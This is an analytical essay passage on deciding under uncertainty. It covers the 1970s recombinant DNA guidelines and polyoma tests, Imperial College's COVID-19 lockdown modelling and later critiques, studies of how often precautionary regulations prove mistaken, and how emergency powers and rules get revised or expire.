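The NIH also commissioned a direct test of the last step. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two of its virologists, asked whether bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus could infect an animal with that virus. They chose polyoma, which infects mice so easily that even a small amount of escaped virus should have been detectable. In a maximum-containment laboratory, their team inserted the complete viral DNA into weakened K-12 bacteria, fed or injected the live bacteria into mice, and checked the mice for infection.

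The mice that received live bacteria did not become infected. The team also tested the viral DNA without bacteria, and Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* that injected DNA could infect mice, but 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficiently than the intact virus. Mice that ate the DNA did not become infected. Putting the DNA of a tumour virus into gut bacteria therefore appeared to make it much less dangerous than the intact virus, which researchers already handled.

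The historian Susan Wright objects to how scientists chose the test. According to a summary of her account in Grist, an environmental magazine, participants in a planning meeting admitted that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but feared the political effect. One called it "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Wright also points out that some test animals developed tumours. The summary claims that no major journal published those results, which is hard to accept because the team reported its tumour tests on hamsters in *Science* in September 1979.

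Wright's point about the choice of organism is stronger. Negative results with a weakened strain of K-12 and one mouse virus support an exemption for K-12 and similar viruses. They provide little evidence about the risk from a hardier bacterium, or from one that has gained a toxin gene and could do harm without releasing any virus.

Opponents of the research also delayed the collection of evidence about its risks. In May 1977 a plaintiff sued to block the Rowe–Martin study, which was meant to find out whether the plaintiff's fears were justified. The group Friends of the Earth also sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. The government won the first case in March 1978.

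### How the rules came down

Fredrickson thought it was clear within six months of the guidelines' release that they needed revision, but the NIH took another two years to revise them. Meanwhile the science, in his words, "expanded impatiently within" the old rules. The NIH had promised frequent changes but set no procedure for making them, so critics could challenge how each proposal had been developed. The advisory committee started work in January 1977. The new version took effect in January 1979, after a proposed text, two public hearings, 170 letters and a review by the department's lawyers. (Some accounts give 22 December 1978, when the government published it.)

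The 1979 guidelines finally included a procedure for revising them. Anyone proposing a change had to publish it at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee discussed it in public, and the NIH director made the decision. Fourteen new members joined the committee, including six who were not biologists. Further changes to the guidelines then came quickly, according to Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

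| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Exempted many experiments that the NIH now judged harmless and reduced containment for others |
| January 1980 | Reduced physical containment for some K-12 experiments; many researchers had to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Reduced containment for more types of host cell and eased notification again |
| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
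| April 1982 | Kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of certain experiments |

About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so the July 1981 exemption covered most of the field. Johnson does not give the exact share of experiments exempted.

In 1981 David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed going further by turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. The committee considered several versions and in February 1982 voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept the rules mandatory. By then the rules mainly concerned the minority of experiments for which nobody had equally reassuring evidence.

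This flexibility came from the written procedure for revision rather than from the standing committee, which the NIH had throughout the freeze of 1976 to 1978. The procedure was an early form of planned adaptation, and it worked more easily because the NIH could amend its guidelines without returning to Congress. The graded system also allowed officials to move one class of experiments down a level without declaring the whole technology safe. Because most work had continued under containment, laboratories kept learning, and American researchers had completed more than 250 recombinant DNA studies within four years of the Berg letter. A total ban would have stopped most of that work, and perhaps the polyoma tests as well.

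New evidence was only part of the reason for the relaxation. The polyoma results were published from March 1979 onwards, after the first large revision had taken effect, so the public justification for that revision was the Falmouth reassessment and experience with the technique. Commercial interest was also growing. The Supreme Court ruled in June 1980 that inventors could patent genetically engineered organisms, and worries about international competition added to the pressure for lighter rules. The evidence about K-12 justified its exemption, but how quickly officials would have acted without these pressures is less clear.

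### Self-government or overreaction?

Admirers of Asilomar credit the scientists with noticing a possible danger in their own work, stopping before anyone was hurt and resuming carefully. The decision to pause looks reasonable on the evidence of 1974, because a new organism that could reproduce might have been impossible to recall, while scientists could end a voluntary pause by agreement. Fredrickson rightly says that the absence of any disaster afterwards should not count against them.

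Fredrickson described the initial pause as honourable but thought it had set off a "dangerous overreaction" among politicians and activists, which obstructed research for years. In *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the historian Robin Scheffler argues that regulation did more than obstruct research, because local rules in Greater Boston enabled the modern biotechnology industry to operate there. The region now has the densest cluster of biotechnology firms in the world. Harvard and MIT might have attracted those firms under any rules, but Cambridge's early restrictions did not drive the industry away.

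Other critics thought the scientists had kept too much control. Berg chose the final list of participants at Asilomar, nearly all of them scientists. During the conference, the activist group Science for the People circulated an open letter, written partly by molecular biologists, asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The NIH later held public hearings, which some scientists resented.

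The organisers had also defined the problem narrowly. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a 2025 history of the American and German debates, describes how many people connected recombinant DNA with older hopes and fears about redesigning human beings. The Asilomar statement dealt with infection and ecological harm, so it could not have addressed those fears even if every step of its risk model had been well tested. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that the discussion extended beyond the United States and that the European Molecular Biology Organization, a scientific body, helped to shape guidelines on both continents.

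Deliberate misuse received less attention than accidents. The editorial *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses Asilomar, which scientists organised, alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty organised by governments that took effect a month after the conference. The NIH listed "possible deliberate misuse" as an issue in its draft environmental assessment of 1976, but in June 1982 its advisory committee voted against adding a ban on weapons work to the guidelines because it thought the treaty already covered recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty and was secretly violating it on a large scale. A ban in the NIH guidelines could not have stopped the Soviet programme, since it would have bound only laboratories that the American government could already inspect or defund.

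## COVID-19 lockdowns and the models behind them

In March 2020, COVID-19 was already killing people in Britain, unlike the disease molecular biologists had feared in 1974, which nobody had yet caught. But ministers did not know how many Britons were infected or what share of them would die. A simulation by researchers at Imperial College London helped persuade the government that milder measures would not keep hospitals from being overwhelmed, and on 23 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, ordered people to stay at home.

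### How Report 9 worked

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) published the results on 16 March in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, better known as Report 9. Non-pharmaceutical interventions, such as quarantine and school closures, slow a disease without drugs or vaccines. The team adapted software that its members had developed to plan for an influenza pandemic. The software was later released as CovidSim.

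The program fills a map of Great Britain with simulated people. Census data determine their ages and households, and other data determine the sizes of their schools and workplaces and how far they commute. About a third of infections happen at home, a third at school or work, and a third in the wider community. The team then had to supply numbers for the new virus:

- each infected person infects 2.4 others at the start, a figure known as R0, which came from the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan;
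- the average gap between one infection and the next is 6.5 days;
- 4.4% of infected people need hospital treatment, and 30% of those need critical care;
- 0.9% of infected people die, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 1.4%.

The team estimated the fatality rate from a subset of Chinese cases and adjusted it for the ages of the British population. The rate rose with age, from 0.002% for children under 10 to 9.3% for people over 80.

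In the simulation, with no government action and no change in behaviour, 81% of people in Great Britain caught the virus and about 510,000 died. A rough check gives a similar figure, since 81% of 65 million people is about 53 million, and a 0.9% fatality rate would mean about 475,000 deaths. Fatality rates at the low and high ends of the plausible range would give roughly 230,000 and 790,000 deaths. Ferguson and colleagues called this scenario unlikely, because people would probably change their behaviour without being told to. They also did not count any extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

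They then compared mitigation, which slows the epidemic but lets it run its course, with suppression, which brings the number of people each case infects below one so that the epidemic shrinks. The table gives their results for an R0 of 2.4.

| Policy | Deaths | Peak demand for critical care | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity | None |
| Mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine their households, distance the over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity | 3 months, or 4 for the over-70s |
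| Suppression: isolate cases, quarantine households, distance everyone | 85,000–98,000 | About twice capacity | Distancing in force 68–87% of the time for two years |
| Suppression with schools and universities closed as well | 8,700–39,000 | Within capacity | Distancing and closures in force 71–78% of the time for two years |

More restriction did not always mean fewer deaths. Adding school closures to the mitigation package lowered the peak but cut total deaths by only about 30%, compared with 49% without the closures. Closures left more people without immunity when the measures ended, who could then be infected in a second wave.

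The British government had been aiming for mitigation. Ferguson and colleagues had ruled it out only "in the last few days", after data from Italy and the UK led them to double their estimate of how many patients would need critical care, and the National Health Service became more certain of its limits. New hospital data, more than the simulation itself, changed the advice. They recommended suppression until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months later, but warned that it might not work for that long. They did not estimate its economic cost, so ministers had no comparable projection to weigh against those for the virus.

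A separate model from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine gave similar results. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020) projected 350,000 UK deaths without a response (range 170,000 to 480,000) and found that only periods of lockdown would bring the epidemic under control. The agreement is evidence that the models were programmed correctly, but weaker evidence that the fatality rate was right, because both teams depended on early data from China.

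### Deciding without reliable data

On 17 March the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2020) warned in *A fiasco in the making?* that governments were making momentous decisions without knowing how many people had the virus. Testing was so limited that it might be detecting one in three infections or only one in 300. The fatality rate could not be known either, because most of those tested were the sickest patients.

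Ioannidis's best evidence came from the *Diamond Princess*, a quarantined cruise ship where everyone had been tested. Seven of the 700 infected people had died. After adjusting for their ages and allowing for other uncertainties, he put the fatality rate for the American population at between 0.05% and 1%. Among 53 million infected Britons, that range implies about 27,000 to 530,000 deaths. He thought a lockdown might be "totally irrational" if the true rate was at the low end. He called for repeated tests of random samples of the population and pointed out that nobody knew whether school closures worked or how long a society could endure such measures.

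The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch (2020) replied the next day in *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19*. He agreed that the data were poor, but thought the most important quantity, the number of severe cases, was already visible in hospitals in Wuhan and northern Italy. That quantity is the number of infections multiplied by the share that become severe, and it could be observed without knowing either figure. If the United States had had as many critical cases per person as Wuhan did at its peak, they would have filled every intensive care bed in the country.

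Lipsitch also argued that waiting was dangerous because infections were growing exponentially and intensive care demand lagged about three weeks behind them. An R0 of 2.4 and a gap of 6.5 days between infections imply that infections double about every five days. Ferguson's team also used a five-day doubling time to introduce infections into the simulation, but this was an assumption, not a measurement of growth in Britain.

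| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 128 times |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 18 times |
| 7 days | 2 times | 8 times |

If infections double every five days and a government waits until its intensive care units are full, demand for intensive care will rise another 18-fold, even if lockdown stops the growth in infections overnight. A government that acts a week late starts the lockdown with 2.6 times as many infections. The lockdown then has to last longer to bring infections down to the same level, so the delay increases both the number of deaths and the harm from the restrictions.

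Lipsitch had the better argument about what to do that week. Ioannidis illustrated his case with an estimate of 10,000 American deaths, but he assumed that only 1% of the population would catch the virus and gave no reason why infections would stop there. His lowest fatality rate, 0.05%, soon proved too low for England. At that rate, 28,000 people would have died if everyone in England had caught the virus, but about 48,000 died in the first wave. Ioannidis was right, however, that governments needed random surveys, and Lipsitch's argument does not determine how severe the measures should be or when they should end.

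### Later tests of CovidSim

The first complaints were about the code. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) called for a structured safety argument like those engineers prepare for critical systems, including reasons to think that a program for influenza suited a different virus. It quoted Ferguson's admission that the code was "all in my head, completely undocumented". The team later released its software, and Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon published the files behind the main tables as *CovidSim Report 9*. The files received a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent person reruns the code behind published results.

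Confirming that CovidSim produced the published numbers did not show that the numbers were right. In 2021 other researchers tested how far the program's output depended on its 940 inputs. They selected 60 with help from the Imperial team, then narrowed these to the 19 that mattered most. They ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios, varying those 19 inputs within plausible limits.

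In one scenario, with all four restrictions and an R0 of 2.4, Ferguson's team had projected 8,700 deaths. The new runs averaged almost twice as many, and a few gave five or six times as many. The relative uncertainty in the results was two to three times that in the inputs. Three inputs accounted for half to two-thirds of the variation: the delay before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolate, and the effect of social distancing on contacts. Influenza data could not have settled the last two, which concern human behaviour.

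The researchers also compared both scenarios with the actual deaths. Even the wider range of results fitted badly, partly because the real epidemic had started earlier than the simulated one. The projections for suppression were too optimistic, whereas many opponents of lockdown had alleged that they were too pessimistic. Ferguson's team had not claimed that its projections would match what happened in the coming months. But a minister who saw a single figure for each policy could not have known how uncertain it was.

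Nobody could test the figure of 510,000 deaths in the same way, because people changed their behaviour and the government intervened. Its inputs were easier to check. In the summer of 2020, an Imperial survey called REACT-2 tested about 100,000 adults in England for antibodies and estimated that 6% had caught the virus by mid-July. That implied a fatality rate of about 0.9% outside care homes, which matched the team's assumption in March, although including care homes would have raised the rate.

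### Counting the deaths averted

Another Imperial team, led by Seth Flaxman, tried to measure the effect of the restrictions. According to *The coronavirus response*, a critique of the Imperial models, the team estimated in 2020 that interventions in 11 European countries had averted 3.1 million deaths by early May, and that lockdown itself had cut transmission by 81%. The Belgian state cited the team's work in court to defend its policy.

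"Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe" estimated infections from deaths, because countries counted deaths more reliably than cases. It used the infections to estimate the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects at a given time, and how much it changed when each country introduced a measure. It then calculated how many people would have died if the reproduction number had stayed at its initial level, and subtracted the actual deaths to get its estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted.

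The method's main weakness is its assumption that the reproduction number changed only when governments introduced measures. If people stayed at home out of fear, the method attributed the fall in transmission to whichever measure came at about the same time. The problem was clear in Sweden, where transmission fell without a lockdown. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* tested three kinds of method on American data and found that those without a comparison group tended to overstate the effects of policy, because they attributed voluntary changes in behaviour to it.

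In a commentary on Flaxman et al.'s *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) argued that the reproduction number falls automatically as people become immune, and that the paper's approach contradicted this. They were right in principle about the fall, but it was too small to matter much in England that spring. With 6% of people immune, a reproduction number of 2.4 falls only to about 2.3.

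Some critics think immunity had a much larger effect because the people with the most contacts catch the virus first. *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, which argues against lockdowns, cites a model that allows for these differences in contact and puts the deaths averted at about 132,000. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the large second waves in the same countries the following winter, which should have been far smaller if immunity had nearly ended the epidemic in spring.

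The figure of 3.1 million is best read as the difference between what happened and what would have happened if nobody in Europe had reacted to the virus. It does not measure how much legal orders added to voluntary caution, which a government needs to know when choosing between advice and compulsion. Flaxman's team also could not separate the effects of the other measures, because countries had introduced them within days of each other. Introducing the measures together may have saved lives, but it made it hard to learn which were worth keeping. Years later, the rapid review *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* found that many modelling studies still gave no numerical estimates with confidence intervals.

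### Would a week have made a difference?

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Baroness Hallett, published its findings on political decision-making. According to its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, the UK's four governments did "too little, too late". Poor surveillance had hidden the spread of the virus, but by 13 March 2020 it was clear that there were several times more cases than earlier estimates had suggested. The government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown a week later. Hallett rejected the claim that lockdown was wrong, finding that by 23 March the alternative was an unacceptable loss of life. However, a lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if ministers had introduced the voluntary restrictions sooner.

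The Inquiry also reported that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000, or 48%, by 1 July 2020. The doubling-time table suggests a larger reduction in first-wave deaths, of about 62% with a five-day doubling time and 80% with a three-day one, if growth continues unchecked until lockdown. The Inquiry's figure is probably lower in part because many people had already reduced their contacts between 16 and 23 March, so a compulsory order would have added less.

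Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. GB News also reported that the 23,000 figure came from Ferguson's team, so the researchers whose advice shaped the lockdown had also estimated what an earlier one would have achieved. After the statistics regulator raised the wording too, the Inquiry's secretary accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that saying modelling had "established" the number was "too definitive". The main report says only that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect.

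The uncertainty is large. A 2021 Imperial model by Edward Knock and colleagues gives the same central estimate of 23,000 fewer deaths, but with a wide range: an earlier lockdown would have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to between 15,900 and 38,400. In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022), Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, who were not part of the Imperial team, estimated that 34,000 fewer people would have died by June and that the full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69. But they also moved the voluntary measures forward a week, so their estimate is not directly comparable.

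All these estimates also stop in the summer of 2020. A smaller first wave would have left more people without immunity that autumn, and some of the deaths might only have been postponed. Vaccination began in December, so how many lives an earlier lockdown would have saved in the end depends partly on how the government handled the months between. The claim that locking down earlier would have saved lives is much better supported than any estimate of how many, because an extra week of epidemic growth very likely made a difference.

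### Sweden's voluntary approach

Sweden relied mainly on advice in the spring of 2020. It banned large gatherings and moved teaching for older pupils and students online, but kept restaurants open with distancing rules and most schools open for children under 16. Its Corona Commission, an independent inquiry led by the judge Mats Melin, delivered its final report in February 2022.

The Commission judged Sweden's reliance on voluntary measures "fundamentally correct" and was not convinced that long or repeated compulsory lockdowns were necessary. But it also found that Sweden had done too little at the start. The government should have introduced stricter measures in February and March 2020, including temporarily closing places such as restaurants and shopping centres, and should have questioned its public health agency more. Hallett similarly found that Britain was slow to act, but the two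 inquiries differ on how much compulsion a government needs.

Sweden's results don't settle that disagreement. By the end of June 2020, its COVID-19 death rate was a little below Britain's but about ten times that of Norway, which had closed schools and many businesses in mid-March. Over 2020 and 2021 together, Sweden had one of the lowest rates of excess deaths in Europe, so comparisons that stop after the first wave make its approach look worse. Many Swedes also stayed at home, and a high share live alone. A country with more crowded households or lower trust in officials might have fared worse on advice alone.

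### How the measures ended

Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week, on 25 March 2020. It gave ministers powers over matters ranging from registering extra nurses to detaining potentially infectious people. Most of the temporary powers were to expire after two years. Under pressure from MPs, the government added a review every six months, in which the House of Commons would vote on whether to continue the powers. If the Commons voted no, ministers had 21 days to end them.

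| Review | What the Commons did |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2020 | Renewed the powers by 330 votes to 24 |
| 25 March 2021 | Renewed them by 484 votes to 76 |
| 19 October 2021 | Renewed them without a recorded vote |
| 25 March 2022 | No vote: most remaining powers expired |

MPs had to accept or reject the temporary powers as a package, so they couldn't vote against the detention powers without also voting against the provisions for extra nurses. Ministers could end individual powers, and they dropped some in 2021. After two years, they extended a few provisions on courts and sick pay for another six months, and the rest expired automatically.

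The reviews had limited influence over lockdown because the order to stay at home rested on an older law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Ministers made the regulations before seeking parliamentary approval, and the Commons did not debate the original set until 4 May 2020. The health secretary had to review the regulations every 21 days, and they were due to expire after six months. The Inquiry found that none of the four governments had a plan for leaving the first lockdown, and recommended time limits and regular reports to Parliament for future emergency powers.

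The biggest improvement during the pandemic was in the evidence. In late April 2020, the Office for National Statistics began testing random households, much as Ioannidis had asked. Imperial started a similar survey, REACT-1, in May. Because these surveys did not depend on who sought a test, officials could tell whether infections were rising or testing was just finding more of them. The virus continued to circulate during lockdown, so this research could go on, whereas a ban on a new technology might prevent similar research.

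On 29 October 2020, the REACT-1 study reported that infections in England were doubling about every nine days and had reached almost 100,000 a day. Two days later Johnson announced a second national lockdown. Government scientists had recommended a short "circuit breaker" in September, so the decision was not prompt despite good evidence. The Inquiry thinks a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened the second lockdown or even avoided it.

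The government planned its exit from lockdown better in 2021. Its February plan for England, published almost a year after the first lockdown began, used planned adaptation. It divided the reopening into four steps at least five weeks apart, so that the government could measure the effect of each step before taking the next. Each step depended on four tests, covering the pace of vaccination, how well the vaccines worked, pressure on hospitals and new variants. When the more infectious Delta variant spread, ministers postponed the last step from 21 June to 19 July so that more people could be vaccinated.

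### Schooling after the rules had gone

Ministers could reopen schools quickly, but pupils had still missed months of school. English schools closed to most children in March 2020, and many pupils did not return until September. Schools closed to most children again from January to March 2021. The share of pupils in England who missed at least a tenth of their lessons rose from 10.9% in 2018–19 to 21.2% in 2022–23, long after the last closure.

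School closures are only one possible cause of the fall in test scores. Between 2018 and 2022, the UK's average mathematics score in the international PISA tests of 15-year-olds fell by 13 points. Sweden's fell by 20, although its schools had mostly stayed open. Illness, anxiety and trends that began before the pandemic may all have contributed.

The benefit of closing schools is just as uncertain. Ferguson's team had assumed, based on influenza, that children spread the virus as much as adults and had twice as many contacts at school as elsewhere. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* later simulated 74 countries and found that closures reduced deaths in most of them, by as much as 73% in Thailand. For the UK, however, its central estimate was that closures increased COVID-19 deaths by 7%. This estimate also comes from a model, and a small effect in either direction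 would be difficult to detect. Report 9 had already shown in March 2020 that closing schools could increase deaths under some policies, but it did not estimate how much the closures would harm children.

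## How often early restrictions prove mistaken and how often they are revised

Estimating how often governments restrict something that proves safe would require a verdict on hundreds of decisions, including many that hardly anyone remembers. Such verdicts can be hard to reach, and researchers still cannot say whether closing British schools in 2020 saved lives or led to more deaths. Two research projects offer partial evidence, one by collecting alleged false alarms and the other by sampling risks at random, but neither gives an error rate. The evidence on how often governments revise their rules is somewhat better. Revision also affects when a government should act. In the earlier worked example, a government that never lifts needless restrictions should require almost twice the probability of harm before acting as one that does lift them.

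### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* described hazards, such as asbestos and radiation, that governments had acted on long after the first credible warning. The editors also asked industry for examples of governments acting on false alarms, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner looked for examples themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for a second volume in 2013. They drew on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, a 2007 study by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner.

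The researchers searched the literature on over-regulation and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive, most of them from a handful of books and reports. They accepted a case only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more, on a scale borrowed from climate science) that the risk did not exist. For this evidence they used reviews by international bodies where possible, then national reviews, and individual journal articles only when neither was available.

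| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Four false positives out of 88 cases is 4.5%, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives should not deter governments from precaution. But that percentage depends heavily on the unresolved cases. Excluding the 24 cases that failed for other reasons leaves 64, of which 28 were real risks, four were false positives and 32 are unresolved. False positives make up 6% of the 64 if all the unresolved risks are real, and 56% if none are.

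Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that Hansen and Tickner were also too quick to call risks real, sometimes because no safe level of exposure was known and sometimes because they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as fact. Even a nonexistent risk could be counted as real by these standards, which might explain why they found so few false positives. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that others might classify the cases differently, and they published their criteria and verdicts so that others could check them.

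The definition of a false positive also leaves out the common complaint that a regulation costs too much for the harm it prevents. A billion-dollar ban that prevents a few mild rashes would not count as a false positive, because the rashes are real. Acid rain was classed as a real risk because it had damaged sensitive forests, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States, although most forests showed no known harm. That classification doesn't show whether the controls were worth their cost.

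The sample also cannot give a general error rate, even if every verdict is right. Cases entered the list because someone had complained about them, which probably makes mistakes more common in the list than among restrictions as a whole. But the list may also omit some mistaken restrictions, because a harmless product that regulators stopped before anyone sold it may have left nobody to complain. Sound restrictions that attracted no criticism are missing too, so there is no total from which to calculate a rate.

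### What the four mistakes looked like

Two of the four false positives were not restrictions. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to cause as much damage as in 1970. In 1976 President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population against swine flu after a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and one of them died.

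The swine flu decision was a missed chance to wait. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. According to some accounts, the head of the Center for Disease Control dismissed the idea because distribution would take too long. He had some reason to worry, since only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the big outbreaks in the 1957 pandemic. But British researchers had given the swine flu virus to six volunteers, of whom four developed minor symptoms, and a study of monkeys also suggested a mild disease. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came, and the programme cost the federal government over $100 million, plus $83 million in compensation.

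The other two cases were restrictions, and both lasted much longer. In 1968 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its permission to sell irradiated canned bacon after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved no new uses of food irradiation until the 1980s. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, had to carry a cancer warning from 1977 because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind these tumours did not apply to people, and Congress dropped the requirement in 2000.

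Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can catch over-regulation quickly, but the two standing restrictions lasted about 15 and 23 years. The vaccination programme ended within a year, though it was a single campaign that would have ended anyway. Most of the delay in lifting the restrictions came from the time scientists took to reach a firm conclusion, rather than from regulators' reluctance to act on it. The FDA began to approve irradiated foods two years after a World Health Organization review in 1981 found them safe.

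### Drawing risks at random

*The Reality of Precaution*, a 2011 book edited by Wiener, Rogers, Hammitt and Sand, examines whether Europe regulates more cautiously than the United States. According to Fabry and Garbasso's (2014) summary, which has the same title, researchers listed 2,878 risks that people had worried about on either side of the Atlantic between 1970 and 2004. They picked 100 at random, which avoids relying on famous cases, and scored each risk by how early and how strictly each side had acted.

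Of the 100 risks, the United States had been more cautious on 36 and Europe on 31. The two were equal on 21, and the researchers could not score the other 12. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) adds that only about 5% of the risks fitted a popular theory that Europe had overtaken the United States in caution around 1990. The theory had seemed convincing because its supporters cited well-known examples on which Europe had become stricter, such as genetically modified food. They paid less attention to mad cow disease and fine particles in the air, on which the United States had become stricter.

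These scores measure relative caution, so two governments that banned the same harmless substance on the same day would score zero. Wiener and colleagues say they did not set out to judge whether precaution was justified, but their sampling method would suit a study that did. If later evidence settled all of 100 randomly chosen restrictions and showed that ten were needless, the true error rate would probably lie between about 4% and 16%. Settling all 100 would probably be the hard part, since many cases on Hansen and Tickner's list remain unsettled.

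A restriction based on very thin evidence can prove right. The FDA barred people who had spent more than three months in Britain between 1980 and 1996 from giving blood, in case they carried the human form of mad cow disease. Fabry and Garbasso point out that no study had then shown that people could catch it through blood. British doctors later identified a few patients who had caught it from transfusions. The FDA kept the rule until 2022.

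### How often governments revisit their rules

American presidents have often told agencies to review their old rules. Jimmy Carter did so in 1978 and Ronald Reagan in 1981, and in 1992 George H. W. Bush gave every agency 90 days to look for unnecessary regulations. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined the results of such efforts, looking at 32 reported initiatives for revising federal rules, mostly on health, safety and the environment. It assessed how many involved planned adaptation, which requires both a review and new evidence.

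Only five of the initiatives both gathered new evidence and used it to revise rules. McCray and colleagues eliminated more than half because they could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or because the changes were trivial. The eliminated initiatives included six promises to review rules every two, three or five years. In some other cases, officials changed rules without collecting new evidence. The highway safety agency, by contrast, produced many studies of its past rules, but staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule.

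The five that passed were programmes for air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The most developed is the Environmental Protection Agency's programme for air pollution. The law requires the agency to review each standard every five years. Its early rules covered airborne particles of all sizes. Research then linked smaller particles more closely to ill health, so the agency narrowed its standard to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Some of the programme's standards for pollutants became stricter and others looser. The agency often missed its deadlines, and it began several reviews only after a court ordered it to.

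McCray and colleagues drew their figure of five out of 32 from programmes that already claimed to review rules, so the share of all American rules that officials revise is probably far lower. They also searched informally and may have missed some good examples.

Agencies have understandable reasons to leave rules alone. Firms may resist spending money to comply with a rule that could soon disappear, and officials who change their minds look weak. Reviews also take money that could go towards new rules. Neither companies nor campaigners push hard for reviews. McCray and colleagues suspect that companies would rather live with a poor rule than a changing one, and that campaigners fear losing if they have to contest the same rule repeatedly. In the leading cases, the pressure for regular review came from outside the agency, usually from Congress.

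In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide on the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates plane crashes but does not license aircraft. It has made more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted over 80% of them. A fixed review date also encourages research, because scientists and their funders know that somebody will use the results. Few people will pay to study whether a rule was a mistake if everyone regards it as permanent.

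### Do emergency powers only grow?

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American governments take on new powers in wars and depressions, give up only some of them afterwards, and so end each crisis larger than they would otherwise have been. This is called the ratchet effect, after a tool that turns in only one direction.

Spending figures give the claim limited support. Federal spending rose from about 10% of national income in 1940 to over 40% in 1944, but fell to about 11% by 1948. Higgs was more concerned with the government's authority than with its spending, and his case is stronger there. An unused power may remain in law until a later government finds a purpose for it. In 1917 Congress gave the president wartime powers over foreign exchange, and in March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt relied on the same law to close the country's banks in peacetime.

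The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule challenged the ratchet theory in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003). They saw no good reason why emergency powers should expand but never contract, since the voters, courts and legislators who accept an emergency measure can also withdraw it. Britain's Coronavirus Act supports their view, because most of its remaining temporary powers expired on schedule. A fair test of the theory would need a list of emergency powers drawn up at the start of each crisis, because studying only the laws that survived exaggerates how often such powers persist.

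Sunset clauses have had mixed results, and in two US cases they did not ensure that evidence decided whether a measure continued. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A ten-year federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, although researchers had reached no firm conclusion about its effect.

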